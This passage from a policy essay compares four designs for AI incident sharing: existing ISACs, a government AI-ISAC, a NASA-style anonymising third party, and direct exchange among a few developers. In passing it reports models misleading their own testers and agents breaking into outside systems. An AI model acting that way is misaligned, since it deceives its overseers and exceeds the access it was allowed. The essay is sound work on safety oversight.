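Developers and governments could build on what exists in at least four ways. None of them settles every objection.

| Design | Objection it answers best | Main objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Extend existing ISACs | Trust takes years to build | Incident accounts reveal capabilities and faults in a firm's own product |
| Create a dedicated AI-ISAC | Important developers are outside the present group | Firms are cautious in front of officials |
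| Have a trusted third party pool near misses | Firms must admit their own faults | So few developers are easy to identify |
| Let a few firms exchange accounts directly | Models change within months | Other developers learn nothing |

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres. It says that AI is just one of an attacker's tools, that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing, and that the existing centres already discuss AI threats and exchange intelligence with government. IT-ISAC has its own role to defend, but its point about duplication is fair when the threat is a criminal who uses AI. The point doesn't apply when a model misleads its own testers, because the grain companies and voting machine makers in IT-ISAC could do little with a report of that, and a developer would have no reason to give them one.

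The second design is a centre focused on AI. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI-ISAC where developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence, partly to catch attempts to tamper with models. A government can tell developers about foreign spies in a way that competitors can't, and it can invite companies that the FMF has not admitted. The centre would be well suited to the government briefings that experts ranked second. C2 ISAC is a discouraging precedent for sharing incident accounts, since some of its founders had held back in a government-run centre. A private AI-ISAC would avoid that problem but would have to win members' trust from the start.

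A trusted third party could take the names off reports of near misses and look for patterns, as NASA does for pilots. Gekker and colleagues suggest developing ways to anonymise and combine AI incident data and restrict access to it for this purpose. NASA also destroys its record of who sent each report. If the third party did the same, a plaintiff who demanded its files would learn little, although the developer's own copy would still exist. The third party could publish general lessons for everyone, including developers in China.

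The small number of AI developers is a serious obstacle to sharing incidents anonymously. The carmakers' partnership releases a result only when it includes data from at least three manufacturers. If an AI body copied that rule, a new kind of failure would stay secret until two more developers had suffered it. Without the rule, competitors could often guess which developer had reported the failure. The third party could instead publish the remedy, such as a way to isolate a test environment, without describing the incident. This would protect the developer but may leave engineers elsewhere unconvinced that the remedy is worth adopting.

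It could also accept reports from individual engineers, since NASA got candid accounts within months by going to pilots instead of airlines. But the FAA could waive penalties for pilots who reported, while an AI engineer mostly fears losing their job. California protects certain employees from retaliation when they disclose catastrophic risks, but most near misses would fall well short of that standard.

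Direct exchange among a few firms is the quickest design, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to have begun something like it. A researcher can call a counterpart the same day and answer questions. The three firms also share the recent experience of having had agents break into outside systems. But this design does not hide capabilities from the rivals most able to copy them, and it leaves an account in each participant's files that a plaintiff could demand. It also depends on a few people, and private talks among three large companies are the most likely of the designs to worry an antitrust lawyer.

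The last two designs would work better together. A could explain its failure in a closed meeting to a handful of counterparts, who could ask questions and repair their own systems that week. A neutral body could then remove details that identify A or describe its model, and publish the remedy some weeks later for developers that did not attend. The second step would need analysts who understand both machine learning and security, and Gekker and colleagues say that few people do. It would also need A's permission, which A is more likely to give once its model is no longer the newest.
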